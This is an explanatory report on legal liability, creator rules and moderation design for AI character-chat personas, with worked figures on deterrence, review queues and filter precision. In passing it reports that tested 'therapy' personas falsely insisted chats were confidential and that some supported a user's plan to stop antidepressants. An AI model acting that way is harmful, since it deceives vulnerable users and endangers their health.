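The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material that a user has stored, provided the host does not know about it and removes it promptly once it finds out. This rule fits a persona's name, greeting and definition well, but it fits the replies badly because the platform's model wrote them and the user who opened the chat did not store them. The Act also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything they store, and it requires platforms to explain removals and hear appeals.

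A separate EU directive on product liability may matter more for a persona's replies. It covers software, including AI systems, and recognises medically established psychological harm. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, so it covers the software that turns a creator's text into a conversation but probably not the text itself, a distinction close to the one drawn in *Garcia*.

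In an open letter in November 2024, the British regulator Ofcom said that the Online Safety Act covers services where users make chatbots available to other users, and that whatever those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. That classification might give a platform immunity in the United States, but in Britain it means the platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps against it and protect children. A platform that fails to do so can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, though the fines do not compensate anyone who was harmed.

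Chatbots that talk to users one to one, with nothing shared between users, could fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. The change matters less for character-chat platforms, which Ofcom already considered covered because their users publish personas for each other.

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI, which were published in draft in December 2025 and took effect in July 2026, put the main duties on the provider. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI, to watch for signs of dependence, and to have a human take over when a user threatened suicide. People who run such services can also face criminal charges. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material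 for profit, partly because of what its characters had written to paying users. The developers appealed.

### Cases against creators

Prosecutors have charged at least one creator. In January 2025, James Florence, of Plymouth, Massachusetts, agreed to plead guilty to seven federal counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. He had harassed a university professor for years, partly by using CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI to make personas that imitated her. He gave the personas her home address and other personal details, and set them up to have sexual conversations with strangers and invite those strangers to her house.

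The model wrote the replies in those chats too, but this did not help Florence. He had supplied the address and the instructions, and the personas were part of a long campaign against someone he knew. His intent was therefore much easier to prove than that of a creator whose romantic character turns cruel late in a chat. The case is little guide to how the law treats careless creators, because stalking law requires an intent to harass, intimidate or harm.

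Imitating a real person is harder to punish when it isn't part of a harassment campaign. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered a Character.AI persona that used the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. The company removed it after the family complained. American defamation law generally does not protect the dead. Rights over a person's name and likeness vary by state, may end at death, and often apply only to commercial use, and most creators earn nothing from their personas. The federal Take It Down Act (2025) covers intimate images, including faked ones, so it could apply to a persona's picture but not to its text.

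Garcia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania all left creators out of their lawsuits. The platform was easier to find, had more money, and could change every persona at once.

### Rights holders' notices

Companies that own famous characters have had more success against creators' work than most people harmed by personas have, and they have not needed to sue the creators. Section 230 does not shield platforms from copyright claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act does, but only if the platform removes infringing material promptly after a valid notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. A platform therefore takes a serious legal risk if it ignores a large studio's notice, and it loses little by deleting an amateur's persona.

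Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025 objecting to the unauthorised use of its characters. In a passage that the Kentucky Attorney General quotes, Disney also complained that some of the chatbots were "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". Character.AI said it had removed Disney's characters. It had already deleted many Harry Potter personas in late 2024.

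Such notices could apply to much of the catalogue, because characters from existing films, games and books are common. Some of these characters are old enough to be out of copyright, and a parody may be lawful. But to contest a removal under the Act, creators must give their real name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which few pseudonymous hobbyists would do over a persona.

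The notices are also a poor tool for safety. They remove a gentle Winnie-the-Pooh as well as an abusive one, but leave an equally abusive original character in place. A creator who loses a persona this way learns which names to avoid, but not how to write a safer character.

### Would suing creators deter them?

The argument for creator liability is that people take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. It depends on their being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people whose wealth is smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, because they cannot lose more than they own. For a creator, this gives:

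Expected cost = p × min(D, W)

Here p is the chance that a court holds the creator liable, D is the damages, W is the creator's wealth, and min(D, W) is the smaller of D and W.

| Hypothetical creator | p | D | W | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could pay in full | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Typical hobbyist | 1% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Hobbyist, with damages ten times higher | 1% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
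| Hobbyist, ten times likelier to be held liable | 10% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $200 |

The hobbyist has only $2,000 to lose, so damages above that amount make no difference to them. Their expected cost would reach $1,000 only if they had a 50% chance of being held liable, which is impossible to achieve with about a million creators, most of them pseudonymous.

Shavell found that the legal standard also matters. Suppose a hobbyist values an hour of their time at $15, and spending it on revising a persona would halve the chance of harm. If creators had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, the hour would cut the hobbyist's expected payment from $20 to $10, saving less than the hour is worth. If the law excused every creator who took reasonable care, the same hour would remove the whole $20, and a sensible hobbyist would spend it. Liability for carelessness could therefore encourage easy precautions,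 such as deleting a real address or stating that a character is an adult. It could do little about replies that no revision would prevent, and a court would struggle to define reasonable care when the model often does not follow the creator's instructions.

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), law professor Reinier Kraakman analysed the alternative of making gatekeepers liable. A gatekeeper is someone who can stop another person's wrongdoing by withholding support, such as an accountant who refuses to approve false accounts. Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense when penalties on the wrongdoers do not work and when gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act, can reliably prevent the harm, and can detect it at reasonable cost.

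Platforms meet the first two conditions, because hobbyists are hard to deter with damages and a platform with stricter rules could lose some of its most-used personas. The third is less certain, because a creator rejected by one platform can try another. Whether platforms meet the fourth depends on the harm, since a slur in a greeting is much easier to detect than a persona that slowly encourages a user to stop eating. But when the harm is in a persona's replies, the comparison with an accountant understates the platform's role. The platform chose or trained the model that wrote them, so it is responsible for its own conduct as well as for failing to stop the creator's.

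Platforms can run out of money too. The two winning bids for Character.AI's assets come to a little over $52 million. Even if all of it went to injured users, it would pay only about 520 claims of $100,000. Shavell's analysis therefore also applies to a loss-making start-up, whose investors may prefer to grow quickly and let it fail if claims arrive. This is a good argument for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, or for compulsory insurance, as well as lawsuits afterwards.

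One reply from supporters of creator liability is that criminal law can deter people whom damages cannot, because a creator with $2,000 has as much to lose from a year in prison as a rich one. Britain, for example, has made it a crime to encourage someone to seriously harm themselves, and a creator who wrote a self-harm "coach" with that intention could be guilty of it. But prosecutors must usually prove intent, which limits criminal liability to the worst cases, and few people would want to imprison a 14-year-old for a badly judged persona.

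The case for liability is stronger when a creator deliberately imitates a real private person. The creator knows who will be harmed, and the harmful part is often in the text itself. The victim also has strong reason to complain and may have a good idea who is responsible, so p is much higher than for a persona that harms an unknown reader. An order to take the persona down and leave the victim alone works even if the creator has no money.

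Identity checks would also raise p by making creators easier to find. But in the table, a tenfold increase in p brings the hobbyist's expected cost to only $200, and the checks would put creators' privacy at risk. Many creators write intimate or sexual fiction that they would not want connected to their legal names. Character.AI's adult accounts and chat histories may have a new owner less than three months after the bankruptcy filing. If the platform had collected identity documents from every creator, those could have been for sale too.

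The most serious objection is that liability would deter harmless creators more than malicious ones. The formula leaves out the cost of defending a lawsuit, which could easily exceed $2,000 even for a creator who wins. Someone determined to cause harm may accept that risk or use a false name. Mr Pettifer's creator earns nothing from him and might delete him if threatened with a lawsuit. Writers of dark but lawful fiction would have even more reason to stop, because they cannot predict how the model will play a murderer or a jealous husband.

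Platform liability can suppress lawful fiction too. A platform that faces large claims gains very little from any one persona, so it will be tempted to delete whatever looks risky, as it does when a studio complains. A narrow rule would limit the damage on both sides by making creators answerable for what they deliberately wrote, such as a real person's address or an instruction to encourage self-harm, and platforms answerable for how their models reply. Most creators would then face little legal risk, so the platform's own rules would have to be the main influence on them.

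## Writing rules and showing them while a persona is being made

People who create personas may never look up the platform's rules. Someone who makes only one persona may see only the creation form. A useful rule therefore has to be short enough to fit beside a text field and clear enough for the creator to apply without help.

### Rules that two reviewers read alike

Rules work better when they refer to something people can point to in the text. "Don't glorify violence" is a poor rule by this standard, because a creator writing a boastful warlord can't tell whether the boasting counts, and two reviewers may disagree about it.

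Some of JanitorAI's rules depend on the reader's impression, such as the *Violence* guideline's rule that torture must not be "fetishized, glamorized, or presented as desirable". Creators can check a draft against other rules in seconds. For example, the *Real Life Tragedies* guideline lets them write about a "mafia" or "drug cartel" but not name a real one, such as the Sinaloa Cartel.

A good rule also says which fields it covers and gives examples close to the line, since nobody needs help with the obvious cases. "Don't glorify violence" might become:

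> A character may commit or boast about violence within the story. Creators may not use any field to praise a real attack, name its attacker or victims, give instructions that would work in real life, or urge the reader to hurt anyone outside the story. For example, a warlord may be proud of burning an invented city but may not admire a real massacre.

Platforms differ in how much they hold creators responsible for. ISEKAI ZERO, an AI storytelling service, limits its *Content Creator Guide* to what creators "directly author and control", such as profiles, first messages and tags. Cantina, an app where users add AI characters to group chats, has a broader rule. Its *Community Guidelines and Policies* makes whoever adds a character responsible for what it generates there. ISEKAI ZERO's approach better matches what creators control.

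To test a rule, a platform can have two reviewers judge the same drafts separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 100 drafts, but only 10 are the same ones. They agree on 80 drafts, 10 that both flagged and 70 that neither did. Two people flagging 20 drafts each at random would agree on about 68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 20 disputed drafts show where the wording needs work. Trying the rule on some creators also helps, because trained reviewers can learn to agree on a rule that still confuses a newcomer.

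### Three hard cases

Character.AI's rules come from ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* (2026), an archived copy from May that still matched the platform's text in October.

| Case | Character.AI | JanitorAI | Cantina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain in dark fiction | Bans promoting or depicting "real-world violence, torture, gore" | Allows fictional crime, torture and abuse with warning labels, but bans glorification and real cases | Lists violence and self-harm among prohibited bot content |
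| "Therapist" persona | Tells users not to seek or provide medical advice | Has 12 policy categories, none of which mentions professional advice | Prohibits misleading or harmful advice on sensitive topics |
| Real public figure | Restricts impersonation but does not define the "permissible contexts" for it | Allows recognised celebrities, but not influencers, living politicians or dictators | Requires the person's consent |

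Character.AI's rule on villains is ambiguous because "real-world" might describe only the violence, or the torture and gore as well. If it describes only the violence, the platform bans an invented torturer. The clause also refers to bold storytelling, so Character.AI probably means to allow such a character, but creators shouldn't have to guess whether it's allowed.

Its rule on professional advice has a different fault. It addresses people and not personas, so the creator of a "therapist" could reasonably reply that they have never advised anyone. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, had a better rule. A 2024 version of its *Community Guidelines* told users not to publish content that offers therapy or professional advice, or claims to be able to. A reviewer can find such a claim in a persona's greeting. The rule would have covered Emilie, the "psychiatrist" in Pennsylvania's lawsuit.

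JanitorAI has the most detailed rules on real people. Its *Harassment* guideline, clarified in November 2026, treats a streamer's avatar or role-play character as a depiction of the streamer, even if the two look nothing alike. Changing the name slightly or adding a disclaimer does not change this.

But detailed rules can conflict. *Real Life Tragedies* prohibits real dictators, "past or present", yet it lists Julius Caesar, who was dictator of Rome, as a permitted character. Detailed rules can also be crude. JanitorAI bans wars that began after the Second World War, so even a thoughtful persona of a nurse in the Vietnam War breaks the rules. It also bans Second World War battlefields, partly because of what the model might generate. That reason is sensible, but creators could not have worked it out from their own drafts.

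### The dispute over dark fiction

The case for allowing dark personas starts from the freedom adults already have to choose what fiction they read. Kieserman and colleagues found that many intimate personas resemble the plots of romantic fiction, including its dangerous men and unequal relationships. They also found that some readers complained that personas made a story too sexual or violent, while many others complained that personas held back. No single limit would satisfy both groups, which is an argument for labelling personas and letting readers choose.

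JanitorAI allows themes of abuse and even sexual violence between fictional adults if creators add content warnings under its "Dead Dove" guidelines. Fan fiction writers use this phrase to warn readers that a story contains exactly the disturbing material its tags describe. Storychat (2026), another AI storytelling platform, allows dark themes only for adults who switch off a content filter.

Critics reply that a persona differs from a book because the reader takes part, the story adapts to them, and no author has decided where it ends. Kieserman and colleagues cite early research suggesting that such chatbots reinforce patriarchal ideas. A reader could repeatedly practise giving in to a controlling partner, and some readers will have a partner like that at home.

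Other objections concern real victims. Internet Matters' *What is Character AI?*, a guide for parents, describes personas that imitated Brianna Ghey, a British teenager murdered by two other teenagers, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. Character.AI deleted these personas after learning about them. The guide also reports personas of the sex offenders Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, and says children could still read those personas' opening messages.

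These cases are a strong argument against using real crimes, but a weak one against dark fiction in general. An invented murderer has no victims whose families might come across the persona. A ban on real cases is also much easier to apply than a ban on glorification, so it makes sense to make that the firm rule.

It is harder to tell whether playing out fictional abuse changes what readers accept in real life. Kieserman and colleagues studied creators' text and Reddit posts, but answering this question would require a study that follows readers over time. Until there is better evidence, the most defensible rule lets adults choose labelled dark fiction but prohibits creators from stepping outside the story to excuse or encourage real abuse.

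### Why well-meaning creators break rules

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who break rules because they don't know them from people who break them knowingly. Clearer rules mainly help the first group.

Research on Roblox suggests why this group might be large. Zhang, Gui and Kou (2026), in *Improving Family Co-Play Experiences through Family-Centered Design*, describe "harmful designs", meaning game features that can hurt players regardless of how other players behave. One example is an unmoderated social feature that draws players into inappropriate actions. They note that hobbyists, not professional developers, make most of Roblox's more than 40 million games. An earlier study by Zhang, Moradzadeh, Gui and Kou examined how creators come up with harmful designs together. An idea that other creators have already praised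 may well seem normal by the time someone builds it.

Roblox's rules give the example of "sad rooms", which its creators build as places where players can go for support. A teenager might add a bedroom to make the place cosier without realising that this gives strangers a private space to meet children. The creator of a comforting "therapist" persona can make the same kind of mistake, because both are thinking about the person they want to help and overlook who else might turn up or how ill a user might be.

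### Posting the rules

Displaying rules can change behaviour, as Matias showed in an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes the experiment, which Matias published in full in 2019. Software posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and said that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators did not know which discussions had the notice. Over 29 days, the experiment covered 2,190 discussions, with 18,264 comments from newcomers.

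The notice increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average and the chance that a comment followed the rules by about 8 percentage points. Without the notice, that chance was 52.5%, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*.

These figures suggest that the notice could increase the number of unacceptable comments even as it raises the share that are acceptable. For every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, about 53 would be acceptable and 47 would not. With the notice, there would be about 170 comments, roughly 104 acceptable and 66 not. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but Matias also warns that total removals may have risen. A platform that counted only violations might therefore drop a notice that was working.

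Matias could not tell whether the notice changed how people wrote or which people chose to write. The study also counted every kind of removed comment, so it doesn't show how much the notice reduced harassment. The notice was public, so newcomers could see what was expected of everyone else. Creators fill in a form alone, so a similar notice might affect them less.

General appeals to good behaviour look less promising. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven types of message as they entered a simulated social media feed. The messages included appeals to empathy, to social norms and to the reader's reputation. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The experiment measured how people responded to posts, not what they wrote, but it is a reason to prefer a specific rule to a request to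 be kind.

### Warning people as they write

Reddit's Post Guidance feature is closer to what a persona form could do. Moderators write rules that check a draft for particular words or patterns. If the draft breaks a rule, the user sees a message while still typing, and the rule can also block the post.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the feature in 2023 in 33 forums that volunteered, each with 2 to 32 rules. They randomly gave it to half of the 97,616 people who opened the posting form on a desktop computer, then tracked everyone for 28 days.

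| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% | −7.8% to −3.5% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% | −15.8% to −10.2% |
| Posts that stayed up | +5.8% | +0.6% to +11.2% |
| Removals by Reddit's automatic filter | −34.9% | −37.0% to −32.8% |
| Removals by moderators | +2.7% | −1.7% to +7.2% |
| Reports from other users | −9.4% | −14.4% to −4.1% |

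People with the feature submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. They also received 36.1% more upvotes, although this gain might shrink if everyone had the feature, because posts compete for attention. The effects were similar for newcomers and regulars, which is encouraging for platforms where most people create personas only occasionally. Results varied widely between forums, and the feature had larger effects in forums that had set up many rules.

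Neither Reddit experiment involved personas, and fixing a persona can take more effort than adding a question mark to a title. But the same mechanism should work for persona creators, because they too have a draft they want to publish.

### Roblox's questionnaire

Roblox asks creators to declare what their games contain. According to Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance* page in August 2026, the declaration covers violence, blood, fear, romance, alcohol and many other subjects. Creators must base their answers on the most extreme thing a player could encounter, however rare it is.

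A hypothetical pirate game has frequent fights in which defeated pirates vanish. Because the violence is "mild" but frequent, the game gets a Mild label and is eligible for accounts for children as young as five, subject to some further requirements. A single realistic wound would raise the label to Moderate, for players aged nine and over. If the creator adds a tavern that serves rum, the label becomes Restricted, and only players who have proved they are adults can enter.

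The form also has a question about whether players can interact with generative AI. The interaction counts as "extended" if the AI remembers earlier sessions, or if the main purpose of the game is talking to a character without a time limit. Interaction with almost every persona on a character-chat platform would count as extended.

If moderators find a false answer, they send the creator feedback and may remove the label. Nobody can play an unlabelled game, so the creator has to fix the answers to get players back. Repeated errors or hiding adult content behind a lower label can lead to further penalties. Roblox's *Updates to Content Maturity and Compliance Moderation Policies* acknowledges that creators may need a few tries to answer correctly, and says the company reserves severe penalties for those who ignore repeated warnings. Creators can appeal.

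Some creators say the feedback doesn't help. One wrote in reply to the announcement that moderators had rejected a non-violent label three times, even after the creator removed all the blood and weapons. The creator gave up, put everything back and accepted a Mild label. A Roblox employee answered that moderators play every game on which they give feedback. The complaint shows how a puzzling rejection can lead a creator to give up trying to comply, though forum complaints can't establish how often moderators are wrong.

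Roblox has since relied less on long declarations. In April, Roblox (2026) announced that it would study how players aged 16 and over behave in new games before deciding whether the games suit younger players. In October, it began cutting the number of questions creators must answer to publish a game from as many as 30 to one, and letting them invite friends to test the game first, according to GameBusiness.jp's *Roblox、ゲーム公開時の質問が最大30問から「わずか1問」に* (2026).

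A persona form should be short too, but it can't copy Roblox's central instruction, because no creator knows the most extreme thing a model might say. Its questions can cover only the persona's written text, such as whether the persona claims a professional qualification, whether it portrays a real person, and how old each character in a romance is.

### One draft, one warning, one revision

The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) quotes a typical "therapist" persona on Character.AI, whose opening message claimed a counselling licence and experience since 1999. A creator hoping to comfort lonely people might draft something similar.

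| Field | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dr Maren, therapist | Maren |
| Tagline | Licensed counsellor. All we say is confidential. | Runs the all-night café. Listens more than talks. |
| Greeting | Hello, I'm Dr Maren. I have treated depression for over twenty years. Shall we begin your session? | It's past midnight and the café is empty. Maren pours you some tea and sits down opposite. "Rough day?" |
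| Definition | Gives expert advice on mental health and medication | Is not a therapist and says so if asked. Never advises on medication. If the reader mentions self-harm, drops the story and urges them to contact a crisis line |

Between the two drafts, a good form would show a warning like this:

> Your draft presents Maren as a licensed therapist who will treat the reader. A persona can't hold a licence, and someone who is unwell might believe Maren does. Your tagline also promises confidentiality, but we store chats. Maren could instead be a friend who listens, or a therapist in a story about other people. If you think we have misread your draft, you can send it to a reviewer.

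The warning identifies the problem, explains it and suggests how to keep what the creator cared about. If it said only "This persona violates our policy on professional advice," the creator might just delete the word "licensed" and try again.

The revision removes the false claims from the page, but it can't guarantee safe conversations. When the Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested five therapy personas on Character.AI, all five falsely insisted that chats were confidential, and two eventually supported a user's plan to come off antidepressants. A model playing Maren might also promise confidentiality, whatever the definition says.

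### Keyword lists and evasion

A list of banned words is the simplest way to trigger a warning, but words are poor evidence of harm. In 1996, AOL's filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. A list that includes "kill" would flag Mr Pettifer for killing time between trains. One that includes "licensed" would catch Dr Maren, but also a persona who is a licensed pub landlord.

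Lists also miss personas that use ordinary words. The line "You are her patient" on Emilie's page contains no word that a list would ban. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts break a rule, and a list flags 40 of them along with 360 harmless ones. Its recall is 40% and its precision is 10%. Nine out of ten warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and creators would soon ignore the warnings.

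A language model could judge the whole draft instead. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to extend guidance to rules that no word pattern can capture, but they point out that moderators would lose some precise control. Moderators can see exactly why a word list flagged a draft, while a model's judgement is harder to inspect.

Warnings can also help people evade a rule, since someone who learns that a word is banned can disguise it with punctuation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found signs of this. Among people who submitted at least one post, moderators removed posts 17.7% more often from those who had seen the guidance. This comparison is less reliable than the main results because the guidance affected who went on to submit. Still, it is consistent with the overall results, in which removals by the automatic filter fell but removals by moderators did not.

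The form should explain some rules and enforce others without explaining them at that point. Honest creators often claim a false qualification, forget a content label or use a real person's name, and a precise warning helps them. Few people sexualise a child by mistake, so explaining which phrase triggered the check would mostly help people trying to evade it. It is safer to hold such a draft for a reviewer. Creators do sometimes forget to mention that a character is an adult, but the form can ask everyone who writes a romance for each character's age, which doesn't reveal how the checks work.

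## Reviewing personas before and after publication

Warnings on the creation form help creators who want to follow the rules, but a platform has to check submissions to find personas from those who don't. It can check every persona before readers see it, publish everything and check what readers report, use software to pick out risky personas, or check a persona only after it has attracted a set number of chats.

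To compare these designs, we can imagine a platform where creators publish 5,000 personas a day and 5% of them, or 250, break a rule. Each reviewer works seven hours a day and spends three minutes on each persona. Three minutes is enough to read a name, tagline and greeting, but a full 32,000-character definition is over 5,000 words long and would take about 20 minutes.

### Checking everything first

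Reviewing all 5,000 personas takes 250 hours a day, or about 36 reviewers. Creators also publish at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the platform has to employ about 50. A large platform might need more. If Character.AI's roughly 18 million personas had arrived evenly over three years, reviewing about 16,000 a day would have occupied 117 reviewers each day.

Mod repositories also review uploads, on a smaller scale. CurseForge, which hosts mods for Minecraft and other games, reviews around 2,000 new projects a week, not counting updates, according to its *How to Pass Moderation Review*. In *Moderation as a service*, it promises game studios a decision on each new mod within 24 hours. But *Better Moderation Process*, a user's post on CurseForge's suggestions site, says that manual review of rejected mod bundles took from several hours to several days.

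Modrinth, a rival repository, aims to review projects within 24 to 48 hours. But Fen reports in *Project Review Times*, a page on Modrinth's help site, that waits now average two to four weeks and sometimes exceed a month. Waits had already reached several weeks when Geometrically (2025) called them "unacceptable" in *Creator Updates, July 2025* and announced three hires, bringing Modrinth's moderation and support staff to seven. Hiring can lengthen a queue at first because experienced moderators have to stop reviewing to train new ones. A project that needs changes also goes to the back of the queue when its creator resubmits it, so a small mistake can double the wait.

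Reviewers who read every submission mostly find problems that are visible on the page. At CurseForge, reviewers most often request changes because a project's description is poor, such as one that says only that a mod "adds a pickaxe". Fixing these descriptions makes the catalogue more useful but doesn't make it safer.

OpenAI's GPT Store is a closer precedent for personas. It opened in January 2024 for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised human and automated review. Its rules prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", yet *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of them by searching for words such as "girlfriend". OpenAI also required a privacy policy link from any GPT that used an outside service. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025)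 found accessible links for only 92 of 109 such services, and one GPT still had a placeholder address, which a simple program could have caught.

Meta's AI Studio, which let people make AI characters for Instagram and other Meta apps, had a review queue too. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the queue covered characters meant for close friends or the public, but not those meant only for their creator. Some rule-breaking characters still reached users. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus* describes one that had exchanged over 2,000 messages with users before its removal. Without figures for how many submissions OpenAI and Meta rejected, outsiders can't tell what share of the rule-breaking ones passed review.

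Prior review also changes what people submit. The best evidence comes from Facebook, where a group's administrators can require approval for every post. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared thousands of groups that turned this setting on with similar groups that didn't. Published posts fell from about 80 a day to 30. Moderators rejected over a third of submissions in the average group, but members also submitted fewer posts, down from 76 on the first day to 58 four weeks later. Each published post drew nearly twice as many comments. The share of published posts that members reported fell from 0.75% to 0.10%, compared with a fall from 0.78% to 0.60% in the other groups.

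Groups often switched approvals on just after a burst of trouble, so matching them with similar groups may not remove every difference. The study also can't show whether the people who stopped posting would have written good posts or bad ones. Effects were milder on Wikipedia. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and Hill, 2022) used data from 17 language editions to study a system that holds edits for approval. The system had moderate effects at most on the number and quality of contributions, though it may have discouraged people without accounts.

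How long approval takes probably matters a great deal for personas. Half the Facebook groups approved posts within about three hours on average. A creator who expects an answer that quickly might take more care over a draft, but one who expects to wait three weeks may not bother, especially since the typical creator makes only a couple of personas and has little invested in the platform.

### Publishing first and waiting for reports

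JanitorAI puts a report button on every persona's page, and users can also report content by email or support ticket. JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* says that moderators review every report. Reporting does not delay publication, and moderators review only what someone has reported.

A platform that reviews personas only after a report depends on users to complain, and a user who wants a persona to praise their starvation diet has no reason to. Until someone reports it, the persona stays in the catalogue, where other creators may take it as a sign of what the platform allows, and its own creator doesn't learn that anything is wrong.

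Platforms can also be slow to act on good reports, as Kieserman and colleagues found when they reported a persona to Character.AI. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they had found in the GPT Store. OpenAI replied five days later and asked them to fill in a public form for each GPT, which was impractical because their tests had flagged 459. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone.

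An attack on the mod sites in June 2023 shows how well reporting can work. CurseForge had three layers of protection: automatic scans, moderators who read project pages and suspicious files, and user reports. According to CurseForge's *Safeguarding our community*, the attackers wrote new malware specifically for Minecraft mods, and every commercial antivirus program missed it. The malware, called fractureiser, targeted passwords and login details. The attackers uploaded infected files from new accounts, and they also infected a computer at Lunar Pixel Studios, a major creator, and used the studio's account to add malware to its popular projects.

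Other mod makers noticed, and within hours a group of them had traced a server that the malware depended on and persuaded the hosting company to take it down. CurseForge then built a tool to recognise infected files and used it to search its whole database. Users had downloaded about 6,500 infected files, on a site that handles tens of millions of downloads a day. In *Infected Minecraft Mods Lead to Multi-Stage, Multi-Platform Infostealer Malware*, the security company Bitdefender dates most of the program samples it examined to late April and 1 May, so the attackers had probably spent weeks preparing.

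A platform that finds a new kind of harmful persona can likewise search its catalogue for close copies. It should also hesitate before exempting trusted creators from review, because the attackers wanted a trusted account. But persona readers are less able to raise the alarm than mod makers, who could all open the same file and compare findings. Each reader of a persona has a different, private conversation.

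Better user reports would help reviewers. Roblox lets players capture the scene they are reporting and highlight the problem, and about 15% of eligible reports include a highlight (Roblox, 2025). A character-chat platform could similarly let users attach the messages that upset them. The reviewer could then see whether the problem came from the creator's text or from the model.

### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

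In January 2026, a former volunteer moderator of a character-chat platform said it had a backlog of 125,000 reports and three active moderators. If each report takes four minutes and each moderator works eight hours a day, a generous assumption for unpaid volunteers, the three can handle 360 reports a day. They would need 347 days to clear the backlog if no new reports came in. The former moderator was one of the three, so the remaining two would need 521 days.

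New reports do arrive, so the general formula is:

Days to clear the backlog = backlog ÷ (reviews per day − arrivals per day)

Moderators can clear a backlog only if they review more reports each day than come in. If 300 new reports come in each day, three moderators reduce the backlog by only 60 a day and need nearly six years to clear it. With 360 new reports a day the backlog stays the same size, and with more than that it grows.

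Daily review capacity should comfortably exceed the usual number of submissions, because submissions come in surges. Modrinth regularly gets them at weekends. The 36 reviewers on the hypothetical platform can check 5,040 personas a day, only 40 more than usually arrive. If 6,000 arrive one Saturday, 960 are left over, and clearing them takes 24 days. With four more reviewers, only 400 are left over, and they are cleared by the end of the next day.

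A platform that can't afford this can at least handle reports by severity instead of in the order they arrive. Otherwise, with a year-long backlog, a report about a sexualised child would wait behind 125,000 others, many of them presumably much less serious.

### Letting software choose what people check

Software can read every persona and send only the suspicious ones to a human reviewer. Suppose it flags 80% of the personas that break a rule and 20% of the harmless ones.

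| | Break a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 950 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 3,800 | 3,850 |
| Total | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |

The software's recall is 80%, but its precision is 200 ÷ 1,150, or 17%, so about five flags in six are wrong. If it removed everything it flagged, 950 innocent creators a day would lose a persona. It is much more useful for choosing which personas people should review. Reviewers would find a violation in about one in six personas instead of one in twenty, and the platform would need nine reviewers instead of 36.

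Precision falls further when violations are rarer. Roblox counted about 1 trillion pieces of content between February and December 2024, and detected violations in as little as 0.01%. Its voice-chat filter has a false-positive rate of 1%. If a filter with that rate screened a million items, of which 100 broke a rule, it would wrongly flag about 10,000, and at most 1% of its flags would be right. This is only an illustration, since voice chat may have more violations than other content. Roblox reports that the voice filter's recall is 92% higher than its first version's, but this relative improvement doesn't show what share of violations the filter catches.

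Roblox is the largest example of this design. Images, audio and video go through automatic checks before they appear, and software screens each game whenever its creator publishes or updates it, according to Roblox's *Policies & Procedures Governing Content Moderation*. Human reviewers then look at the games the software flags. Roblox says it lets AI take over a task only when it has much better precision and recall than people working at the same scale, and that it uses people for rare cases, investigations and appeals. It trains its filters to err towards removal, but Roblox staff told creators in *Creator AMA (Economy)* (2024) that they could not guarantee catching every violation on the first try.

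CurseForge rebuilt its checks similarly after fractureiser. Simple tools now scan the code of each new mod, and more powerful ones examine only the parts that look suspicious. CurseForge then rejects the mod or reviews it manually. In *Our Mod Approval Process*, CurseForge admits that false alarms have increased.

A second check can reduce false alarms, but it also lets more bad personas through. Suppose the hypothetical platform runs its 1,150 flagged personas through another filter with the same error rates, and the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. The second filter would flag 350 of them, of which 160 break a rule. Precision rises to 46%, but the two filters together miss 90 of the 250 bad personas, compared with 50 for the first filter alone. In practice, the filters would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain in precision would be smaller.

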